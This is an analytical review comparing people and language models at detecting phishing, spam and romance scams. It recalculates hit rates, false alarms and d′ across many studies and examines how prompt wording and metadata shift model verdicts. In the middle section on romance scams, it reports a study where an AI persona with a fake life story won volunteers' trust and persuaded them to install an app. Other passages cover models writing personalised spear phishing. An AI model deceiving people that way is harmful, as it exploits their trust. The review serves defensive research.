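Recipients know whether they ordered a parcel, whether they have an account with the bank and how their boss normally writes. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise about a suspicious email they remembered. Respondents considered whether they had expected the email and what such emails usually look like and ask for. Filters and IT experts lack this knowledge about other people's mail. Respondents could also ask other people for advice or check with the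 sender. The survey excluded anyone who could not recall a suspicious email, so it describes what people do after they notice something suspicious but not how often they notice.

Attackers can acquire some of the same knowledge. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and had a model write an email tailored to each. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, whether written by people or models. Expertise does not guarantee detection either. Hunt, who had doubted the genuine FedEx text, later admitted in *Weekly Update 445* to falling for a real phishing message.

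Security analysts see headers, link destinations and reports from other staff, so they can tell when forty people have received the same "personal" request. They usually don't know whether any of those people was expecting it. Experts also use technical evidence to judge email in their own inboxes. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, found that they typically become suspicious when something such as a link requesting an action makes them think of phishing, and then look for technical details that can establish whether the email is phishing.

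A language-model classifier relies on general knowledge from its training and whatever the developer puts in the prompt. Its training may cover what FedEx notices usually look like, but not whether a particular recipient is waiting for a printer. A developer could give it access to the recipient's calendar, orders and past correspondence, which would provide some of the context the recipient has but reduce the recipient's privacy. Any comparison between people and models therefore also reflects differences in the information available to each.

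### Phishing, spam and valid mail in one dataset

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, tested how much such extra information helps. They started with 3,300 real emails labelled phishing, spam or valid. People donated 300 of these from private and work inboxes, and the rest came from public collections. A language model rewrote each email six times, at three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations, bringing the total to 23,100 emails. Every rewrite kept the label of its original. The dataset also has an "intent" label, which records the action the email requests, such as following a link or opening an attachment, not whether the sender is honest.

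Two models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, sorted the emails twice, first using only the subject and body, and then also using the sender, links and attachment names.

| Result | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with metadata | Gemini, text only | Gemini, with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Phishing emails called valid | 1,190 | 882 | 33 | 13 |
| Spam correctly identified | 25.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 24.7% |
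| Originals misjudged in all seven versions | 510 | 575 | 467 | 491 |

Adding metadata hardly changed accuracy because its effects cancelled out. It helped both models recognise phishing and cut the number of valid emails that Gemini labelled as phishing from 398 to 215, but it also led both models to accept more spam as valid. This makes sense if spam is defined by the recipient's lack of consent, because an official sender address is good evidence that an email isn't phishing but no evidence that the recipient asked for it.

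When a model misjudged an email in all seven versions, it had nearly always labelled spam as valid. Each model consistently misjudged only two valid originals on text alone, and none with metadata. Toth and colleagues accept that the line between spam and valid mail is partly subjective, since a conference invitation may be welcome to one person and a nuisance to another. A study with only two labels has to put spam on one side or the other, and the choice affects its results. On text alone, Gemini labelled 434 spam emails as phishing. If spam counts as legitimate, Gemini's false alarms rise from 398 to 832, although the pool of legitimate mail grows too.

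The benefit of metadata for phishing detection is less certain than it looks, because most of the metadata was synthetic and the instructions for creating it depended on the label. Phishing emails had to have look-alike or invented domains, while spam and valid emails could have official ones. A model could therefore do well by spotting odd domains. Toth and colleagues justified the rule by assuming that standard sender checks would catch a fraudster who used an official domain. But those checks don't catch hijacked accounts or misused DocuSign notifications, so the dataset leaves out the attacks where metadata would help least.

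One email that Gemini was consistently counted as getting wrong had been mislabelled as phishing. Gemini called it spam from the text alone and valid when it also had the metadata. The researchers found that the original, from a widely used phishing collection, was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They kept the wrong label for the experiment and corrected it in the published dataset.

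Wrong labels are common in other fields too. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are incorrect. If a random 5% of the labels in each class of a phishing test were wrong, a perfect reviewer would appear to have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, for a d′ of 3.29. A reviewer who caught 90% of phishing messages and flagged 5% of legitimate ones would appear to catch 86% and flag 9%, which lowers d′ from 2.93 to 2.39.

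Systematic labelling errors can do more damage than random ones, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that most errors in common test sets are systematic. If the people who labelled a phishing collection judged emails by appearance, they will have marked some clumsy but honest ones as phishing. A model that also judges by appearance would then be scored as correct when it repeats their mistakes, while a recipient who knew the sender and rightly judged the email honest would be scored as wrong.

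### When one message is too little to judge

The previous sections covered judging messages one at a time, which doesn't suit romance and investment scams. The opening "wrong number" text is fraudulent because the sender already plans to take the recipient's money, but evidence of this may take weeks to appear. The wording is little help either. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile scam messages posted on Reddit, found that more than 95% resembled other scams in meaning but not in sentence structure. Romance and wrong-number scams had no recognisable templates.

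In August 2026, news reports described an experiment in which AI outdid people at this kind of scam. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that bots persuaded people to install a "sketchy" app 46% of the time, against 18% for humans. The figures come from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), which used a harmless app.

Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with typing delays, small typos and a made-up life story. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks and, on the last day, asked the volunteer to install an app.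 Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the AI higher trust scores than the person (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

With 22 participants, the compliance rates amount to about ten people versus four. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so the choice of app may explain some of the gap. The human partners were also university staff doing this as part of their job, and lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The experiment is decent evidence that a language model can win a stranger's trust over a week, but it measured compliance, and nobody asked the volunteers to look for fraud.

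Gressel and colleagues separately tested whether automatic filters would detect romance-baiting conversations. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues of 30 to 50 turns a day, covering first contact and trust-building but not the final theft. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. Three moderation tools then processed each dialogue turn by turn, and one flagged turn was enough to flag the whole dialogue. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of them, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's Moderation API 18.8%. The researchers inspected the flags and judged all of them mistaken. One tool, for instance, had classified a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. They therefore reported a detection rate of zero.

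If OpenAI's tool is scored only on which dialogues it flagged, its d′ is about 1.8, close to that of the Nebulon participants. It flagged 18.8% of the scams and 0.4% of ordinary chats, yet it had detected no deception. Conversation length may explain the difference in flag rates, because every extra turn is another chance for a false alarm. A tool that wrongly flags one turn in 1,000 would flag about a quarter of innocent 280-turn conversations. If the ordinary chats were shorter than the scams, they would have been flagged less often for that reason alone.

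The zero detection rate on romance-baiting is weak evidence of how language models perform when developers tell them to look for fraud. OpenAI's and Google's tools are designed to detect toxic language, and they also missed every tax and e-commerce scam. Llama Guard caught 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the e-commerce scams, where the threats and demands for money are explicit, so its failure on romance-baiting is more informative than theirs. Gressel and colleagues recommend that models read whole conversations and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. They did not test this, and their dialogues stopped before the theft. A model that waits until money comes up has better evidence but less time to warn the victim.

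Before that point, a scammer's messages may match those of a sincere admirer, so the text alone may not reveal intent, even to someone who reads the whole conversation. A dating or social media platform could still notice that one account is courting dozens of people with the same life story. Scammers seem to understand this, since insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that scammers move promising targets early on to encrypted apps, where the platform can no longer see the messages.

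## Whether language models are more accurate than people

The Starbucks experiment, which Heiding and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, is the source of the claim that language models sometimes detect phishing better than people but are often slightly less accurate. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, published in February 2026, one model scored much higher.

### Twenty emails and a coupon

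The 2023 test gave the same 20 emails to four chatbots, GPT-4, Claude 1, Google's Bard and ChatLLaMA. Four were ordinary phishing emails, four were written by GPT-4, four followed the V-Triad (a set of rules for making phishing convincing), four were written with both GPT-4 and those rules, and four were genuine marketing emails from the researchers' inboxes. With only four emails of each kind, one email changes a model's score for that kind by 25 percentage points. A model that catches three out of four has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for its hit rate. One that flags none of the four genuine emails could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 60%. The researchers called the detection figures an indication and said a larger sample was needed.

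The human figures come from the 112 recruits. Everyone in a group received the same phishing email, and those who didn't click received it again three days later. A recruit who never clicked a link counted as having detected the fraud.

This measure counts everyone who doesn't click as having detected the fraud, even if they noticed nothing suspicious. Suppose 100 people receive a coupon email. Of these, 25 never open it, 30 open it but don't want the coupon, 15 become suspicious and close it, and 30 click. The detection rate is 70%, although only 15 people detected anything. Clicking doesn't prove that someone was fooled, either. The Starbucks emails had a footer explaining that they came from a research study, not Starbucks, so a recruit could read the whole email, understand it and still click.

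People who never looked at their email also affected the results. Only 77 of the 112 recruits answered the study's closing messages, so Heiding and colleagues calculated each click rate with and without inactive recruits. For the email that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad, the click rate was 43% with inactive recruits included and 81% without them. If not clicking counts as detecting the fraud, the human detection rate for that email was 57% with inactive recruits included and 19% without them.

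The recruits also could not have raised a false alarm, because none of them received a genuine Starbucks offer. Many would probably have ignored a genuine one too. If 70% of people ignore a fake coupon and 70% ignore a real one, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and d′ is zero, even though a 70% hit rate looks high.

With a human baseline like this, whether a model is more accurate than people can depend on details such as which question it is asked. Between 56% and 70% of people "detected" the fraud in GPT-4's emails. Claude did worse than people on the intent question, where it got one out of four, and better on the suspicion question, where it got four out of four.

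The share of people who don't click on a phishing email can be much higher than the share who notice it. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation, with more than 50,000 Walmart employees. 7.22% clicked, so by the Starbucks measure about 93% detected the phishing, but only 16.81% reported it. The share who noticed is probably between 16.81% and 93%, since some people delete a suspicious email without telling anyone.

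Mismatched baselines can also make people look more accurate than models. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* compares model failure rates of more than 97%, reached under prompts optimised to make the models fail, with human susceptibility of about 9% to 20% in phishing simulations. The people in those simulations, unlike the models, did not have to judge every email.

### What the 97.25% stands for

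The follow-up, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, is the journal version of the 2024 spear-phishing paper whose chart also mixed click rates with model verdicts. In the third quarter of 2024, the researchers gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model received the sender's address, subject and body, and returned a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a flag.

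| Emails | Number | Claude: mean score | Claude: flagged | GPT-4o: mean score | GPT-4o: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 15 | 0% | 22 | 11% |
| AI-written phishing, real targets | 51 | 83 | 100% | 32 | 15% |
| AI-written phishing, invented targets | 250 | 82 | 100% | 35 | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 76 | 81% | 63 | 69% |
| Phishing written by experts | 9 | 81 | 100% | 52 | 55% |

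The paper's abstract gives Claude's detection accuracy as 97.25% across the 381 emails, with zero false positives. The 97.25% is actually the share of phishing emails that Claude caught, 353 of 363. Accuracy would have meant little here anyway, since 95% of the emails were phishing and flagging every email would have scored 95%.

The "zero false positives" rest on the 18 legitimate emails, all from the researchers' inboxes. If a model's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it flags none of 18 independent emails is (1 − f)¹⁸. The upper end of a 95% interval is the f at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

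f = 1 − 0.025^(1/18) ≈ 18.5%

Claude could therefore wrongly flag almost one in five legitimate emails, even though it flagged none in this test. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, the test would have needed about 370 legitimate emails, with none flagged. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance limits what they can claim about general email filtering.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 18.5%, Claude's d′ would be about 2.8, well above the Nebulon participants' 1.88, although those participants judged different emails. The data put no upper limit on d′, because d′ is infinite when the false-alarm rate is zero.

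The hit rate also depends heavily on one kind of phishing. Of the 363 phishing emails, 301 came from the researchers' own AI tool, which used a single prompt template, and Claude caught all 301. When the researchers asked for its reasons, Claude often cited the sender's address, which they had to fake using domains bought for the experiment. Real attackers often have to fake an address too, but those who hijack a genuine account do not, so Claude may do less well on other spear phishing.

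All ten of Claude's misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy. Claude caught 81% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 90%. Some of these emails came from a 2007 collection of both phishing and spam, so a few of the misses may have been spam that Claude correctly classified as harmless. The researchers also worried that the models might have seen the old emails in training, but Claude did worse on this group than on the new AI-written emails, which suggests that memorization did not explain its success.

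Claude caught all nine expert-written emails, but this is only weak evidence that its true hit rate is above that 81%. A model with a true hit rate of 81% would catch all nine about 15% of the time.

### Why GPT-4o caught so few

GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written phishing aimed at real people. This seems to be partly because the model separated phishing from legitimate mail poorly, and partly because the cut-off was too high for its scores.

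GPT-4o's mean scores suggest that it only weakly separated phishing emails from legitimate ones. On a 100-point scale, it gave these phishing emails 32 on average and legitimate emails 22, a gap of 10 points, compared with 68 for Claude. Both of GPT-4o's means were also far below the cut-off of 50, so most emails would have passed as legitimate even if the model had ranked them well.

Heiding and colleagues published the mean scores but not their spread, so readers can't calculate d′, which depends on both. If the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 5, a ten-point gap would give a d′ of 2, which is fairly good. If the standard deviation were 20, the same gap would give a d′ of only 0.5.

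GPT-4o flagged 15% of the fraudulent emails and 11% of the legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about +1.1. It was close to guessing on these emails and strongly biased towards not flagging them. The estimate of d′ is rough because the false-alarm rate is based on two flagged emails out of 18. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 1% to 35%, which would put d′ between about −0.6 and 1.2.

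A lower cut-off would have caught more phishing but also flagged much more legitimate mail. If the scores were normally distributed, the means and flag rates would imply standard deviations of about 17 for the phishing and 23 for the legitimate mail. Moving the cut-off from 50 to 27, halfway between the two means, would then raise the hit rate from 15% to about 61% and the false-alarm rate from 11% to about 41%. Scores like these are rarely normal, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the two sets of scores overlap too much for any cut-off to screen well.

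GPT-4o was much better at recognising ordinary phishing than AI-written phishing. Its 69% hit rate on ordinary phishing gives a d′ of about 1.7, using the same cut-off and the same legitimate emails. Claude did worst on ordinary phishing and caught all the AI-written phishing.

### How people judge AI-written spear phishing

People have difficulty with AI-written spear phishing, as GPT-4o does. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write phishing emails based on people's public Instagram posts. They recruited 70 people online to rate how suspicious emails were from 1 to 5. Half saw three AI-written spear-phishing emails and two harmless ones. The others saw three real spear-phishing emails from an industry database, along with harmless emails from the same set.

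| Group | Mean rating of phishing | Mean rating of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-written spear phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Saw real spear phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 |

People found the real phishing far more suspicious than the harmless mail, but the AI-written phishing slightly less so. The difference between the two kinds of phishing was large and statistically significant (p < 0.000001). The more personalised an AI-written email seemed, the less people suspected it. They were especially unlikely to suspect emails that followed up on the target's recent activity or impersonated someone.

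The harmless emails may have contributed to this reversal. They came from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and an outsider could easily find a stray business email odd. The phishing emails had targeted other people, so participants couldn't check a detail such as a jazz festival against their own lives. A real target might find such a detail more convincing, or might know at once that the supposed sender was a stranger. The researchers also removed links, one of the most useful clues.

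Comparing these ratings with Claude's perfect score on AI-written spear phishing does not show that models are now more accurate than people at this task. The two studies used different emails, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested filters on the prompts that produced the emails, not on the emails themselves. GPT-4o's scores show that a language model can be nearly as unsuspicious as these participants.

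### People and models on the same messages

Few studies compare people and models fairly, by giving both the same messages, asking both for a verdict, and including enough legitimate mail to measure false alarms on each side. *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) selected 36 studies from 142 records published between January 2023 and April 2025, and concludes that models approach or match human performance in some contexts. But its section comparing models with people cites only two studies, a test of small models by Chang and colleagues and the Starbucks experiment.

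The review also makes the Starbucks result sound stronger than it was. Sivaneswaran and colleagues write that the models sometimes surpassed human detection in accuracy, recall and F1 score. F1 combines recall (the hit rate) with precision, so calculating it for people requires knowing how much legitimate mail they flagged, and the recruits were never tested on any. The review omits the original finding that models were often slightly less accurate than people. A reader of both papers might count them as two pieces of evidence, although the review mostly repeats the Starbucks study.

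The 2026 follow-up contains a partial comparison on the same messages. The 51 AI-written emails in the first phishing row of its results are the ones the researchers sent to participants. About 28 of the 51 recipients clicked, while Claude flagged all 51 emails. A warning from Claude would therefore have reached every person who clicked, whereas GPT-4o would have passed most of the emails without one. This doesn't show that Claude detects phishing better than those people would have if asked to look for it, because they had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and had little reason to be on guard.

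For professional analysts, the best evidence is the Microsoft trial by Bono. It used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The 52 analysts in the control group each judged 25 emails without help. They caught 79% of the malicious ones and flagged about 35% of the harmless ones (d′ ≈ 1.2, c = −0.2). Microsoft's AI agent made no errors on the 93 emails.

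The analysts raised many false alarms partly because of how the trial rewarded them. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one. If an analyst thinks an email has a probability p of being malicious, flagging it earns 4p points on average and passing it earns 1 − p, so flagging earns more whenever p is above 20%. Anyone trying to earn the most points should therefore have flagged many emails that were probably harmless. Their pay also depended on speed, so they had a reason not to investigate every doubtful link.

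The agent's perfect record on the 93 emails probably overstates its ability. In Microsoft's internal tests on large random samples, about 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious, and it caught about 80% of the malicious emails. At that rate, it would catch all 11 malicious emails in the pool only about 9% of the time. If 12% of the mail in the large samples was malicious, as in the pool, it would wrongly flag about 2.7% of harmless emails and would correctly clear all 82 harmless emails in the pool about 11% of the time. It would get all 93 right in only about one trial in a hundred, so these emails were probably easier than usual.

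On the internal figures, the agent would catch about as much malicious mail as the analysts did (80% against 79%) but raise far fewer false alarms. Its d′ would be about 2.8, or 2.5 if a fifth of the mail were malicious, which is still roughly twice the analysts' d′. This is decent evidence that a specialised AI system can outperform hurried analysts at sorting reported mail, but it comes from the company that sells the agent, and the internal measurements used different emails. The agent was also built for this task, so its score doesn't show how well a general model with a short prompt would have done.

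Experts with more time did better than the analysts or the models, in a sense, because their verdicts were the answer key. Such a test can't show when an analyst or model is right and the experts are wrong.

### Why the ranking changes

The table lists results that include both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, from which d′ and c are calculated. Two of the sources are new. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on the same emails. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4 on a mix of synthetic scam messages and legitimate ones, with and without extra information.

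| Reviewer | Source | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | Winokur and colleagues | 74.7% | 11.2% | 1.88 | +0.28 |
| Professional analysts | Bono | 79% | 35% | 1.19 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Heiding and colleagues | 26% | 11% | 0.59 | +0.93 |
| GPT-4o | *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* | 88.9% | 10.0% | 2.50 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* | 88.9% | 2.4% | 3.20 | +0.38 |
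| ChatGPT-4 | *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* | 92.7% | 17.2% | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| ChatGPT-4 with examples | *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* | 94.2% | 3.5% | 3.38 | +0.12 |

GPT-4o looks worse than both groups of people in one study and better than both in another. The choice of human baseline matters just as much, since a model with a d′ of 1.5 would outperform the analysts but do worse than the online participants. The analysts were sorting mail that colleagues had already reported, so their lower d′ doesn't show that amateurs are better than professionals.

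Some tests use human judgement as the correct answer, which limits how accurate a model can appear. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 2,742 scam and legitimate messages from Reddit, Google Images and online workers. Human annotators labelled them "scam", "clean" or "uncertain", using "uncertain" for messages that even experts couldn't classify without more information. The best of nine models agreed with the labels 65% of the time. This is much lower than Claude's 97.25%, but 802 of the messages were labelled "uncertain". A model that identified every scam and every clean message but never answered "uncertain" would score 71%, and one that always answered "scam" would score 47%.

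A ranking can also reverse when the messages change. GPT-4o caught 50% of the phishing that GPT-3.5 had written for invented targets, but only 2% of what Claude had written with the same prompt template. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o in English (2.4% against 10.0%) but more in Bangla (30.6% against 12.9%). On the Reddit scam texts in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, models did well on fake postal and road-toll notices, which tend to follow templates, but struggled with romance and wrong-number scams.

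Chance affects these differences considerably because the test sets are small. The percentages in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* are consistent with a test set of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. If that was the test set, GPT-4o's hit rate of 88.9% means it caught eight of the nine phishing emails, with a 95% interval of 52% to nearly 100%. Heiding and colleagues used plenty of phishing emails but very few legitimate ones. Even so, chance alone can't explain why GPT-4o caught 26% of the phishing emails in one study and 88.9% in the other. The two studies also used different prompts, so differences between the emails may not explain the whole gap.

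Giving a model more information can improve its accuracy by as much as the gap in accuracy between the model and people. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, the researchers built a collection of known scams labelled with their warning signs. Before ChatGPT-4 judged a message, software retrieved relevant entries and added them to the prompt. False alarms fell from 17.2% to 3.5% and misses from 7.3% to 5.8%, which raised d′ from 2.4 to 3.4. The gain might be smaller on real scams, because the test scams were synthetic, and the paper calls for tests on new kinds of scam.

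Information from the recipient has so far helped less. Sivaneswaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told five small models things the email couldn't show, such as whether they recognised the sender. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, and the best model improved from 80.8% to 82.1%. These were early models, and a stronger one might make better use of this information.

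A ranking of models can reflect their thresholds for flagging a message more than their skill at detecting fraud. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Grok-3 caught all the English phishing emails, giving it a higher hit rate than Claude Sonnet 4. But it also flagged 24.1% of the legitimate mail, and its accuracy was 77.1% against Claude's 97.2%. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, a model fine-tuned to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of ordinary conversations. GPT-5 and two Llama models raised few false alarms but missed many scams. A study that counted only caught scams could rank the fraud-tuned model first, even though it raises too many false alarms to be usable.

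Newer models are usually better, but not always. In one study covered by the review, accuracy rose from 80.7% with GPT-3.5 to 97.2% with GPT-4. But on the Reddit texts, Llama 4 Scout missed more than twice as many scams as the older Llama 3.3. GPT-5 did about as badly as Llama 4 Scout, and its provider's interface rejected 6,149 of the 175,430 scam messages because of profanity and other "inappropriate content", which would be unlikely to make a human reviewer miss a scam.

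The research also lags behind the models. Topcuoglu and colleagues published in July 2026 but tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the Claude model with the 97.25% hit rate also dates from 2024. The 2023 finding that models were often slightly worse than people is weak evidence about current ones. More recent results suggest that a good model given the sender and the full text can tell individual phishing emails from legitimate mail at least as well as most people. But no known study has compared people with a model released in 2026 on the same messages.

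## How stable a language model's verdicts are

A test shows how a model performed on one set of messages, with one prompt, on one day. An office that relies on the result needs the model's error rate to stay about the same. That rate can change from one run to the next, after an update, when fraudsters change tactics, and with the wording of the prompt or the language of the message. If only the threshold (c) has moved, the office can correct it by moving the cut-off back, but no cut-off will restore lost sensitivity (d′).

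### The question in the prompt

Models flag more emails when asked whether an email is suspicious than when asked what it is for. Heiding and colleagues saw this with Claude in 2023. When they asked how likely an email was to be suspicious, Claude flagged 75% of the ordinary phishing emails and all of the other three kinds, including the GPT-4 emails, which it had mostly accepted when asked what they were for.

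The 2024 follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, asked five newer models both questions. The researchers expected a direct question to matter because people are also more attentive when asked about suspicious features than when going through their inbox. The test used 20 emails, only five of them legitimate. When asked to rate suspicion from 1 to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, but Mistral Large flagged a lot of the legitimate mail.

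Mistral's false alarms suggest that the question lowered its threshold for flagging emails. Claude's result looks more like a gain in sensitivity, but a model that flags none of five legitimate emails could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 52%.

Wording also affects models' answers in other fields. *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, worded to favour one answer. Models that scored well on each version of a question could still change their answers between versions.

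### Eleven models and ten system prompts

Ron Litvak ran a much larger test of wording, a benchmark called PhishNChips, described in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (March 2026). Eleven models judged 2,000 emails under each of ten system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any message), for a total of 220,000 verdicts. Half the emails were phishing. All the text was synthetic, but the phishing emails contained real malicious links from public databases.

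Six of the prompts mainly give the model a role and say little or nothing about how to recognise phishing. The table shows their average results across the 11 models, with d′ and c calculated from the averages.

| Role in the system prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security assistant, told to err on the side of caution | 93% | 57% | 1.30 | −0.83 |
| Productivity assistant, told to separate safe links from phishing | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
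| Workplace assistant, told that colleagues routinely share documents | 63% | 32% | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| Helpful assistant, told not to be too restrictive | 60% | 36% | 0.61 | +0.05 |
| Email assistant with minimal instructions | 57% | 23% | 0.92 | +0.28 |
| Executive assistant, told to avoid unnecessary delays | 45% | 26% | 0.52 | +0.38 |

Both d′ and c change, but averaging models with different thresholds makes all the d′ values too low, so results for a single model are clearer. As a security assistant, GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing but flagged about 83% of the legitimate mail. As an executive assistant, it missed 97% of the phishing. Across the five roles other than security assistant, it caught about 20% of the phishing on average and flagged about 1.6% of the legitimate mail (calculated from the published averages). The d′ is roughly 1.4 for the security role and 1.3 for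 the other five together, while c goes from about −1.6 to +1.5. The roles therefore seem to have changed how readily GPT-4o-mini flagged messages much more than how well it distinguished phishing from legitimate mail.

Adding a second cautious instruction can make a model catch less phishing. Litvak separately varied the system prompt and the question that came with each email. Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of the phishing emails when both were neutral, 98.5% when only the system prompt stressed security, and 85.7% when both did. These figures cover only phishing emails, so they can't show whether the model's threshold for flagging an email changed or its ability to tell phishing from legitimate email did.

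Other prompts told the models what to look for, and naming a useful cue raised sensitivity, at least on these emails. GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and flagged 3.8% of the legitimate mail (d′ = 3.3) under the domain rule, which treats a mismatch between the sender's and the link's domain as the best sign of phishing. The paper's abstract presents this as the best result, although GPT-5.2 did slightly better with a related prompt (93.4% and 2.0%, d′ = 3.6).

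Under the six roles, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing, largely because it flagged most messages, including 81.2% of legitimate ones. Under the domain rule, its hit rate fell to 75.4%, but its false-alarm rate fell to about 2.6% and its d′ rose from about 0.7 to 2.6. Litvak cites the lower hit rate to argue that such narrow instructions can harm models that are already capable, but the higher d′ shows that Haiku distinguished phishing from legitimate messages better under the rule.

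The domain rule worked so well partly because the sender and link domains matched in 98.4% of the benchmark's legitimate emails. Outside the benchmark, many legitimate emails link to another company's site, for example when a colleague shares a Google document or sends a Zoom invitation. When Litvak tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 synthetic emails of this kind, the model flagged 72.

Fraudsters can also satisfy the rule by registering a domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The benchmark includes 73 such phishing emails, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of them. The table combines the published rates to show how the model's performance under the domain rule depends on the mail it screens.

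| Phishing emails | Legitimate emails | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains differ (927) | Benchmark (1,000) | 98.7% | 3.8% | 4.00 | −0.23 |
| Domains match (73) | Benchmark (1,000) | 30.1% | 3.8% | 1.25 | +1.15 |
| All (1,000) | Domains differ (100) | 93.7% | 72% | 0.95 | −1.06 |
| Domains match (73) | Domains differ (100) | 30.1% | 72% | −1.10 | −0.03 |

In the last row, the model rates legitimate mail as more suspicious than fraud. Between the first two rows, c changes even though the model applies the same cut-off to the same legitimate mail. This is because c is measured from a midpoint that moves when fraudulent messages become less suspicious.

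With minimal instructions, the models caught 81.2% of the 73 emails on average, compared with 43.1% when told to rely on domains. Litvak examined 281 wrong verdicts that came with some reasoning, and in about two thirds of them the models cited consistent domains. The paper's figure of 98% comes from a looser search that also counted phrases such as "no red flags". In one case, Grok's response mentioned an odd link path but concluded that it "does not override domain consistency".

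A revised prompt let models flag an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the 73 emails, and its false-alarm rate rose only to 8.2%. Claude Haiku caught 95.9%, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 2.6% to 67.6%. On these emails, the revision raised GPT-4o-mini's d′ from 1.25 to 2.1 and lowered Haiku's from 2.3 to 1.3. An office that switches models therefore has to test its prompt again, even if the wording stays the same.

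### The same email twice

A language model can give different verdicts on the same email, even when the prompt is unchanged. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next token, but small rounding differences can still change the verdict when two options are almost equally likely. These differences depend partly on how the provider groups requests together.

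*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures how stable verdicts are when models grade other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini was still inconsistent on 7 of 29 questions.

In PhishNChips, Litvak reran ten phishing emails that three models had all passed under the revised prompt, using the same models and prompt. Five of the 30 verdicts changed, although the benchmark used a temperature of zero. The usual rate of change is probably lower, because emails chosen for earlier errors will include some that the model passed only by chance. Litvak offers the other 25 verdicts as evidence that prompts alone can't stop such emails, but choosing emails that the models had already passed made that outcome likely.

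Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, repeated a test on a larger scale with Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and other harms. Across three identical runs, the service's decisions differed for 74 of 2,332 synthetic cases (3.2%). A software company commissioned the study, and the service may not be a general language model. Still, 3.2% is low enough that rerunning a typical message would rarely change the decision.

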